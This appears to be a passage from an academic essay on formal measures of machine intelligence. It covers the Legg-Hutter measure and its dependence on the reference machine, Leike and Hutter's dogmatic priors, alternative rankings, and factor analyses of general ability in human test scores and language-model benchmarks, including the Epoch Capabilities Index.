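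Twenty researchers, teachers and PhD students from a university department each took one test, and a Q-learning program was run on the same twenty tests. The program's average reward was 0.259 and the people's was 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.09 for the program to a lead of about 0.05 for the people. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, but it makes a large human advantage on this test unlikely. Both did worse on more complex patterns, and the correlation was stronger for the program (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

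Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tuned the program by trying 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 practice sessions on similar environments. They don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they infer that the test isn't general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as people. In their view, a test that works for people alone or for machines alone may fail to place both on one scale. They suspect that the main fault is the simplicity weighting, because it makes very simple patterns likely and leaves no room for rich interaction, even in environments of high complexity. They would give more weight to tasks in which the agent builds on earlier knowledge, deals with others, and acts in surroundings that react to it.

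Legg and Veness suggest that the result instead reflects the environments' simple random patterns, which algorithms handle better than people do. They also object that the test differs greatly from universal intelligence. This seems right, because although the test makes short patterns more likely than long ones, it chooses each step of a pattern with equal probabilities, and Good and Evil never respond to what the agent does. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original formula.

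Rejecting a test because people and Q-learning tie on it is also somewhat circular. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis on the experiment, asks whether the scores match the expected difference in intelligence. If we reject a score whenever it contradicts our expectations, it can't correct mistaken beliefs about which mind is more intelligent. A better argument against the test is that its results don't generalise. The people who took it could also read the instructions and do their jobs at the university, and the Q-learning program could do neither. A score on seven exercises with Good and Evil is evidently a poor guide to performance on such tasks. But this counts against the test only if we give those tasks some weight.

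### Weighting tasks by difficulty

One way to make the tasks richer is to put other learners into the environment. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) had several learning algorithms cooperate or compete with agents of different levels of intelligence.

Hernández-Orallo also changed how much each task counts. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) weights tasks by their difficulty, which depends on the complexity of a policy that performs acceptably in the task. This extends his earlier C-tests, which ask people or programs to continue series of letters. In an easier question the series a, d, g, j continues with m, and in a harder one c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d continues with d. A C-test adds up results over a range of complexities, so the simplest questions don't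 decide the total. *C-tests revisited* (2015) proposes giving the same weight to every level of difficulty, and to every acceptable policy within a level. Simplicity weights then apply only to the choice among tasks that a given policy solves, so the test covers a range of solutions instead of a range of environments.

An environment can be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment that has a complicated structure but gives the highest reward whatever the agent does. Describing it takes a long program, so it has a small weight in their formula. By Hernández-Orallo's standard it is one of the easiest tasks, because an agent that does nothing succeeds.

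If G and H faced one task at each of three levels of difficulty, weighted equally, H would win by 0.80 to 0.47. Legg and Hutter considered weighting by difficulty but decided against it, arguing that Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment, whereas difficulty concerns the complexity of good solutions. That argument is reasonable if the weights are meant to express how likely an agent is to face each environment, but less convincing if the aim is to tell agents apart, since an exam of mostly easy questions can't distinguish between the better candidates.

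Weighting tasks by difficulty also requires choices. Someone has to decide how well a policy must perform to count as acceptable. Tasks can be arbitrarily difficult, so someone also has to set a maximum difficulty or choose how fast the weights shrink. With three difficulty levels and equal weights on the two harder ones, G ranks above H when the easiest level carries more than about 68% of the weight.

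## Changing the reference machine, and ranking without weights

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes every length by at most a constant. This limits how much a bad choice of machine can worsen a predictor's performance, but not an agent's.

### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

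Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an example of a bad machine. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and call the result s. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no short program, so its weight is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, but s has a weight of at least 1/2 on it.

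A predictor based on the second machine begins by expecting s. If the true sequence is all 0s, s will probably have a 1 among its first few bits, and the predictor then permanently rules it out. Every other program is only one bit longer than before, so the limit on the predictor's errors rises from K to K + 1. Other machines can raise the limit further. If a machine's shortest program for the sequence has more than 1,000 bits, nothing guarantees that the predictor will make fewer than 1,000 errors. But for any computable sequence the number of errors is finite on every machine, because the predictor sees the right answer after each guess, whatever it guessed.

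An agent sees only the results of its own actions. Suppose a left lever gives a reward of 0.5 every round. An agent assigns 99% weight to the hypothesis that pulling the right lever would end all rewards, and 1% to the hypothesis that the right lever gives a reward of 1 every round. Pulling right has an expected reward of 0.01 a round, so the agent pulls left. Both hypotheses predict 0.5 from the left lever, so after a million rounds the weights are still 99% and 1%. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent misses half the possible reward forever, although all its predictions about the left lever are correct.

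AIXI, the agent that ranks first on Legg and Hutter's measure, has the same weakness. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but generally not those of actions it doesn't take.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove that the right weighting can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They call a weighting universal if it gives every computable environment some weight and the weights add up to at most 1. They discount later rewards and scale the total so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a score of 1. Their construction, called the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy π and a small number ε, such as 0.01.

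1. Take any universal weighting, and let ξ be the combined environment in which chance picks an ordinary environment according to those weights.
2. Define a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
3. Give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the new weighting is universal.
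4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations and rewards, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, ν has about 99% of the total and ξ has about 1%.
5. If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it can expect at most 0.0099. If π promises more than 0.01, AIXI follows π.

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise, and π gets only every third bit right. With this prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. It leaves π only if it expects almost no future reward from following it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on agents that learn among other agents, also says that AIXI may never converge to optimal action with a bad universal prior.

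Making the agent explore more can remove the dependence on the reference machine, but only under a standard that ignores permanent damage. BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore defined in 2013, explores often enough that its average shortfall from the best reward still available shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But once an agent is in hell, its shortfall is zero because no action can bring it any reward. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that this is a good standard, and they add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

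An agent like AIXI needs no such remedy in environments where mistakes are never permanent because it can always return to any earlier situation. Its performance there approaches the best possible, as long as it looks further and further ahead over time.

### A universal weighting under which everyone ties

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, for agents that care only about their first m steps. Every program on this prior's reference machine starts with a key of m bits. A 1 in the key swaps left and right at the corresponding step. All keys have the same length, so an environment and its scrambled versions have equal weight.

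The table shows the total rewards of three policies from the earlier two-step example, in the environment where only left gives a reward. All three policies start with left.

| Key | Switch after failure | Always left | Switch after reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (no swap) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 (second step swapped) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 (first step swapped) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 (both steps swapped) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
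| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same happens with every other environment, so all policies tie overall. Legg and Hutter answered the no free lunch objection by arguing that simplicity weights are unequal and so break the tie. For agents with a limited lifetime, whether that argument holds also depends on the choice of reference machine.

The indifference prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it requires a machine on which every program is longer than 1,000 bits, and the tie no longer holds if the lifetime is extended without changing the machine. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural, and most people would agree.

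### Heaven, hell and a one-bit reversal

A bad reference machine can distort both the intelligence measure and AIXI's behaviour. In Leike and Hutter's simplest example, taking action α first leads to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, and taking action β first leads to hell. This environment gets a weight of 0.999, and an ordinary universal weighting gets the remaining 0.001.

Suppose that one agent scores 0.7 on the ordinary weighting but happens to start with β, and another scores 0.2 and happens to start with α. Their new scores are

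0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007, and
0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.9992.

No agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999. If α leads to hell and β to heaven, the two agents' scores become 0.9997 and 0.0002, so their order flips although neither has changed.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown how to build a machine that favours any chosen environment. In one version of his recipe, the machine runs that environment if the first ten bits of its program include a 1. If all ten are 0s, it runs the rest of the program normally. When coin tosses choose the program, the favoured environment gets 1,023/1,024 of the weight. Every other environment's program is at most ten bits longer than before, so the invariance theorem holds with a small constant. The shorter journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*,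 also concludes that the measure is biased unless something restricts the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter derive three general results:

- If AIXI uses one machine and the intelligence measure uses another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Some computable policy scores that badly, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it.
- For any version of AIXI, some universal weighting gives it a score near 0 and gives another agent a score near 1. The construction makes AIXI's first action lead to hell and every other first action lead to heaven.
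- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal weighting puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Under a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI has the maximum score and acts like that policy for as long as rewards matter much, so the policy scores almost as well.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the main problem is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. But even if every score could be calculated exactly, someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

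Defenders can fairly reply to the extreme results that nobody would choose a machine built to reward doing nothing. But rankings can also change between machines that differ only slightly, as A and B's did. In the earlier example, with environments of 2, 4 and 6 bits, agent G scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and agent H scored 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Another machine might swap the first two lengths, or make the first program just one bit longer.

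| Program lengths in bits | G | H | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 0.247 | 0.220 | G |
| 4, 2, 6 | 0.134 | 0.277 | H |
| 3, 4, 6 | 0.134 | 0.145 | H |

One extra bit raises the limit on a predictor's errors by only one, but here it reverses the ranking of two agents. This can happen even with ordinary machines, since the shortest programs for the same rule in two ordinary programming languages can easily differ in length by one bit.

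### Rankings that hold on every machine

We could instead accept only the rankings that hold for every reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies this rule to a theory built on simplicity weights, and doesn't count anything that depends on the choice of machine as one of the theory's predictions. Applied to intelligence, the rule would rank A above B only if A scored higher under every universal weighting.

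But this rule requires A to dominate B, meaning that A does at least as well as B in every computable environment. If B does better in even one, a machine like Hibbard's can give that environment nearly all the weight, and B then scores higher. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another.

The proof takes two policies, π and ρ, that act differently at some point both can reach while reward is still available.

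1. Let h be a shortest series of actions, observations and rewards after which they act differently.
2. Define an environment that produces the observations and rewards in h. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it gives 0 forever.
3. Both policies earn the same until the end of h, and π earns more afterwards. So ρ doesn't dominate π.
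4. Now swap the two outcomes. In the new environment ρ earns more, so π doesn't dominate ρ either.

Both environments are computable even if the policies aren't, because a program for either environment needs to contain only h and one action. If two policies never act differently while rewards still count, they earn the same reward in every environment, so they tie. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal too.

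The two-step policies show how little the proof requires. The switching policy and the always-left policy both start by going left, and they differ only if the first reward is 0. In an environment where the first reward is 0 and only going right is rewarded on the second step, the switching policy does better. It does worse if only going left is rewarded on that step. In the first example of this kind, agent C did worse than both A and B on two tasks, but no agent does worse than another in every computable environment.

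This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a searcher that looked at the same point twice was dominated by one that didn't, because looking changes nothing in a search problem. When environments can respond to actions, some of them reward looking twice.

The dominance argument uses no weights, so unlike the no free lunch theorems, it can't be answered by rejecting equal weights. Both arguments pair an environment with a twin in which some rewards are different. The no free lunch theorems need the twins to have equal weight, so that gains and losses cancel and all agents tie. The dominance argument only needs both twins to exist, and it concludes that agents can't be compared by dominance. This conclusion is weaker in one respect, because agents can still be ranked by weighted average, but it shows that the order in such a ranking comes entirely from the weights.

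Dominance does rank some agents on a narrower class of environments. In the four consistent two-step environments, the switching policy dominates the one that always goes left, which in turn dominates the policy that switches after a reward. But neither the switching policy nor the one that always goes right dominates the other, because always going right does better where only right pays and worse where only left pays. Restricting the class to simple environments doesn't help much, because the environments in the proof are simple enough to run on a machine with a fixed, finite memory. The class has to exclude the environments that punish sensible actions, which again amounts to choosing weights.

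### The search for a natural machine

If we can't do without weights, we may still be able to find the right machine to measure them with. One suggestion is to admit only machines that can imitate an agreed reference machine, and be imitated by it, after a short program is read. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its machine needs m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

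Limiting the length of translators between machines doesn't exclude every dogmatic prior. According to Leike and Hutter's figures, with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine needs roughly as many bits to imitate the dogmatic one as it takes to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε. If π always takes the same action, its description is very short. A limit can therefore exclude complicated dogmas, which need long translators, but still allow simple ones. Even a limit of ten bits would allow each environment's weight to change by a factor of about 1,000 in either direction. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone still has to choose the reference machine from which to measure.

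Müller tried to avoid that choice by comparing how easily the machines imitate one another. His bad machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one, because it has to read s. He defined a random walk over universal machines. Giving a machine one bit of input turns it into another machine, which treats whatever comes next as its program. A coin toss chooses the bit, unless only one of the two resulting machines is universal, in which case the walk moves to that one. The walk gets from the bad machine to the ordinary one in a single step but hardly ever goes back. If the share of time it spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that share would measure how natural the machine is.

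The walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructed an endless chain of different universal machines in which the walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities, about 29%, is the chance that a walk starting on the first machine never leaves the chain. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at any particular machine is zero.

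The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines, but Müller proves that no such set is the uniquely natural one. In any set that works, we can rename the outputs of all the machines in the same way, for instance by exchanging 10111 and 01000. The renamed machines imitate one another as before, so the new set is as good as the old one, but the weights of the two strings are swapped. Switching between listing gas particles' positions first and listing their velocities first is a renaming of this kind. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

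That argument is convincing for attempts that use only the machines' relations to one another, because renaming leaves those relations unchanged. Someone could still choose a machine for reasons outside mathematics, such as how well its short programs describe the physical world, but then the ranking would no longer be neutral between possible worlds.

Another idea is to average over all the universal machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor that does this, giving each machine a weight and adjusting the weights as it sees more data. He proves that the possible averages are exactly the weightings that single universal machines produce. Averaging therefore doesn't remove the choice of machine, because someone has to choose the initial weights.

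For prediction, the choice of reference machine again does limited harm. If the true source of a dataset starts with a weight of one in a million, Young's bound on the predictor's total excess loss is about 20 bits, however large the dataset. Over 1,000 sequences, that averages 0.02 bits per sequence. The bound holds because the data arrive whatever the predictor does. It wouldn't help the agent with two levers, which never sees any data about the right one.

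A symmetry between rewards and punishments removes some of the bias. Leike and Hutter mention weightings that give an agent that acts at random a score of 1/2. Legg and Veness's test has a similar effect because it runs every program a second time with the rewards reversed. Every agent gets the same average score across the heaven-or-hell environment and its reversed twin, because the agent must take its first action before it has any evidence about which of the two it is in.

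Suppose, however, that the agent first receives a reward of 1 or −1. In one pair of twins, α is the right action after a 1 and β after a −1. In another pair, these are swapped. Both pairs are symmetric. If the reference machine gives more weight to the first pair, one rule of response ranks near the top and its opposite near the bottom. Giving more weight to the second pair reverses the ranking, so symmetry doesn't determine how agents should respond to their rewards.

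### Environments that resemble the physical world

Hibbard proposed replacing universal machines with finite ones. In his first version, an environment is a machine with a limited number of states, and all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Setting a minimum number of states prevents any single environment from dominating the score. Setting a maximum makes the number of environments finite, so complex environments could count for more than simple ones.

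Hibbard then proved that this version can make all agents tie. If no environment returns to an earlier state before time runs out, each reward comes from an entry that the agent hasn't used before, as in the two-step environments, so every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. He doesn't consider this case far-fetched, because by the second law of thermodynamics the universe as a whole never repeats a state, as long as some irreversible process is always going on somewhere.

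Finally, he proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with minimum and maximum program lengths, and using numbers for actions and observations. Short programs that do arithmetic mostly respond to similar actions in similar ways. An agent can then learn from situations that resemble the current one, as people do in a world that never repeats itself exactly.

A minimum length rules out a machine on which one very short program decides nearly everything, and a published language is harder to rig than an arbitrary universal machine. But the ranking still depends on the language. A language with built-in arithmetic makes physical motion easy to describe, and one with built-in operations for grammar or bargaining would give more weight to other tasks. Hibbard accepts this. He adds the arithmetic to make the environments resemble the physical world, and says that the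 usefulness of a formal measure depends on how its weights reflect our world. This is the most practical of these repairs because Hibbard acknowledges that somebody has to choose the weights and gives a reason for his choice, though it means giving up the aim of measuring intelligence across all possible worlds.

### Ranking agents by election

In Alexander's election, the environments vote and an ultrafilter decides the result, without using program lengths or the sizes of rewards. An ultrafilter is a rule that determines which sets of environments are large enough to win. The empty set never wins, and any set that contains a winning set also wins. If two sets win, so does the set of environments they have in common. For any set, either it or the set of all other environments wins, but never both.

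These rules produce a total order, with ties allowed. For any agents A and B, the environments divide into those where A earns more, those where B earns more, and those where they earn the same. Exactly one of these three sets is a winning set, so either one agent ranks above the other or they tie. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C in the environments that belong to both sets. Those environments also form a winning set, so A ranks above C.

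This rules out the earlier cycle among agents D, E and F. D beat E on the first and third tasks, E beat F on the first and second, and F beat D on the second and third. No task belongs to all three sets, so if all three won, the empty set would have to win too, which the rules forbid.

Nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter, the kind in which no single environment decides everything. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide the ranking either, because the rules would then let one member of that set decide everything alone. An agent could beat another in the first billion environments on the list and still rank below it by losing in all the rest. Alexander objects that Legg and Hutter's measure depends almost entirely on simple environments, but his own ranking doesn't depend on anything that anyone could observe in a finite number of tests.

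It also doesn't rank an agent higher for being versatile. Alexander defines a team of two agents that acts as one or the other, depending on the first observation. He proves that if both members of one team rank above their counterparts in another, the first team ranks above the second. He also proves that a team always ties with one of its members. Suppose one agent excels whenever the first observation is an even number and fails otherwise, and a second agent does the opposite. The team that uses each where it excels does well everywhere, yet it only ties with one of them. Most people would say the team has more general intelligence than either.

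The choice of ultrafilter determines the ranking, much as the choice of weights did. If two deterministic agents earn different rewards in at least one environment, then infinitely many environments favour the first agent and infinitely many favour the second, because the heaven-or-hell environments have infinitely many variations. Different free ultrafilters can therefore rank the two agents in opposite orders. Alexander accepts this disagreement and suggests that different ultrafilters might measure different types of intelligence.

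## A general factor in test scores

Nobody can test a mind in every conceivable environment. The tests people set cover a much narrower range, and the choice of weights may matter less there. If minds that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, very different weights can produce similar rankings.

### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relation. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single hidden variable, general intelligence or *g*, explains the pattern.

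Krakauer (2026) summarises later findings by psychologists in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The pattern recurs across sets of tests, populations and cultures, and one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Versions of *g* from independently assembled sets of tests correlate above 0.95. *g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

Suppose that four tests all correlate with one another at 0.6. Each test's scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, variance being a measure of how much scores differ from person to person, so the total variance is 4. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the best weights are 1/2 for every test, and the variance of the sum is

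1/4 × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.6) = 2.8.

This first component accounts for 2.8/4, or 70%, of the total variance, and the other three account for 10% each. If n tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so with twelve tests and the same r it would be about 63%.

Factor analysis in the strict sense separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. It treats a person's score on test i as

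xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ,

where f is the person's level on the common factor, λᵢ is the test's loading (how strongly the score depends on the factor), and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. Two tests then correlate at the product of their loadings. In the example each loading is √0.6, or about 0.77, and the factor accounts for 60% of the variance of each test. It also accounts for all the variance that the tests have in common. The same correlations therefore give a general factor of 70%, 60% or 100%, depending on the method.

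A general factor makes people easier to rank because one person is more likely to outscore another on every test. If four tests are unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people does better on all four is 12.5%. If the tests correlate at 0.6 and the scores follow bell curves, the chance rises to about 47%. In the other 53% of pairs of people, each person does better on at least one test, so their order can still depend on how the tests are weighted.

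### Factors among AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on about 30 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56.

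In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; published in *Intelligence* in 2024), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They tried to sort the benchmarks into categories from a leading theory of human abilities, but no statistical model with those categories fitted acceptably. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge fitted well. They prefer to call the result general achievement, because the benchmarks mostly test acquired knowledge.

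*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) covers 4,395 models, almost all of those on a later version of the same leaderboard. Its tests were 19 sets of puzzles on subjects such as sarcasm, logic and keeping track of shuffled objects.

Two studies use the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a snapshot from 6 July 2026 and analysed the 96 entries with scores on all twelve of its benchmarks. Krakauer instead collected scores mainly from developers' own reports. He covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks.

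| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | about 30 | Factor analysis, three factors | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis, factors specified in advance | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis, five factors | 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% of total variance |
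| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Principal components | 79.4% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Factor analysis, three factors | 74.5% of common variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% of total variance |

### Why the studies disagree

These percentages differ partly because the studies calculated them differently. Ilić and Gignac's 66% is the share of total variance that a factor explains, while Zhu's 79.4% is the share that a component explains, which also includes some variance specific to single tests. Ilić and Gignac's twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.73 on average, so a first component calculated from them would explain at least 75% of the variance. This accounts for most of the gap between the two studies. Krakauer's 90% comes from only five benchmarks, and small sets raise the first component's share.

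The number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them. Parallel analysis, the usual rule, generates random data of the same size and keeps only the components that are larger than chance would produce. In Zhu's data, the first component has a variance of 9.53, and chance would rarely produce more than 1.79. The second has a variance of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule keeps only one. The threshold falls as the sample grows, which is one reason the same rule gave five factors for Kearns's 4,395 models. Zhu also cites a study that found eight factors among 60 models under a looser rule.

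Several factors and one general factor can also describe the same data. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlates at 0.43 with their language modelling factor and at 0.51 with their reasoning factor. Correlated factors can have a general factor above them. The psychologist John Carroll's survey of human abilities has a similar structure, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and narrow ones at the bottom.

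Whether one factor dominates can depend even on the scale of the scores. Kearns found one dominant factor when he used percentages of correct answers. He then converted the percentages so that differences near 0% and 100% counted for more. On such a scale, ignoring lucky guesses, moving from 98% to 99% counts about as much as moving from 50% to 67%. After the conversion, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance. Adding the models' size to the analysis afterwards left these shares almost unchanged at 41%, 36% and 14%, though Kearns attributes the disappearance of the dominant factor to that step.

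Another way to compare one number with several is to test which predicts scores better. Zhu did this with four economic benchmarks, which are meant to resemble paid professional work, hiding each in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear, and the other eight benchmarks showed a similar improvement on average when tested the same way. With prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic benchmarks less well, the average did better than the factors. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

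Zhu's correlations are high, averaging 0.79. If all twelve benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.79 and the scores followed bell curves, one model would beat the other on all twelve in about 42% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 0.05% if the benchmarks were unrelated. But in more than half the pairs, each model would win on at least one benchmark. Those are mostly pairs of similar overall strength, which are the ones people argue about.

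### What falls in "The Rise and Fall of G"

The models' scores on the first component kept rising with each generation, although the title of Krakauer's paper may suggest that their general ability went down. But the component accounted for less of the variance among models released at about the same time. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the next six months, and 64% for four models released after that. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the first two periods, its share fell from 92% to 77%.

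Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. At first, companies all took the same approach, training larger models on more data. Later they turned to different designs, to models that reason at length before answering, and to tools such as code interpreters. This explanation may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The last figure is based on only four models, too few for any test, and no second component passed parallel analysis in any period for which he could run it.

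The share can also fall without any specialisation. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated specific one, and the specific abilities all have a variance of 1. If the general ability has a variance of 4, the tests correlate at 0.8 and the first component of four tests accounts for 85% of the variance. If rival models become more alike in general ability and its variance falls to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the share to about 63%, even though the models are no more specialised than before. Benchmarks on which many models approach full marks can have a similar effect, because they leave little variation to explain, as Krakauer himself notes.

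He also removes the first component and examines the correlations that remain. On five benchmarks they average −0.24, and he interprets the negative ones as trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another. However, this calculation produces negative correlations even without trade-offs. When all tests count about equally in the component, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so if one is above zero, others must be below it. With five tests that have equal remaining variances, the average correlation is −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative. Difficult science questions and school arithmetic have a remaining correlation of −0.80, while difficult science questions and competition mathematics have one of +0.59. This fits his distinction between reasoning and routine execution, though it rests on 19 models.

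### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks go out of date within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models from different periods. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In simplified form, the expected score is

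1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Psychologists use similar curves for single test questions.

The scale can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, and model R scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The second benchmark must then be 10 points harder. Model P took only the first and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above R. Model Q took only the second and scored 50%, which also puts it 10 points above R, level with P.

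This works only if a single dimension describes the models. If R is weak at the kind of task in the second benchmark, the benchmark looks harder than it is and Q is placed too high. With many linking models, these errors tend to average out, unless the linking models share the same weakness.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale's units by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150. A value's meaning comes from the scores it predicts. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at about 142, with 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark.

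A good fit shows that one number per model and a curve for each benchmark can reproduce most of the known scores, which makes the index a reasonable summary of progress on existing benchmarks. It doesn't show that the models have a single ability, or that a step from 130 to 140 is as large as one from 140 to 150. Stretching the scale at one end and bending the curves to match would leave the predictions unchanged. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ in this respect. It adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they test, so a change in the pace of the index may partly reflect a change in the tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI describes its method as an early attempt.

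### From one factor to one intelligence

Most of the dispute, about people as well as models, is over whether correlated scores imply a single underlying ability. The correlations are real, but several kinds of cause can produce them.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests is enough to produce a general factor. Suppose the mind has a very large number of small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 60% of them. Any two tests then share on average 60% of their abilities, so they correlate at about 0.6. Four such tests reproduce the earlier example, in which the first component accounts for 70% of the variance, although no ability in this mind is general.

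Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed another account, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help one another develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. In a simplified version with four abilities, each ends up at the level it would reach alone plus a fifth of the final level of each of the others. If the levels they would reach alone are uncorrelated and equally varied, the final abilities correlate at 2/3, and the first component accounts for 75% of the variance. Here *g* describes the outcome of development rather than causing it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that explains the pattern. Overlap and mutualism are both consistent with psychometric *g* without requiring psychological *g*.

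Among AI models there are more obvious common causes. Larger models do better on nearly everything, and so do newer ones. In Kearns's data, size accounts for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, and in Zhu's, release date accounts for about half. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, much of the general factor would reflect age, because older children do better on every test.

Adjusting for these causes weakens the factor but doesn't remove it. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Adjusting for date lowered the first component's share in Krakauer's data from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. The remaining correlations may have other common causes, such as the quality of the training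 data.

Kearns goes too far in concluding that the general factor is an illusory stand-in for size. Size might raise scores by giving a model a general ability, in which case adjusting for size would remove the ability one wanted to measure. Zhu makes the same point about adjusting for date, since newer models contain real improvements. The correlation with size is consistent with either a single ability or many separate abilities that all grow with size.

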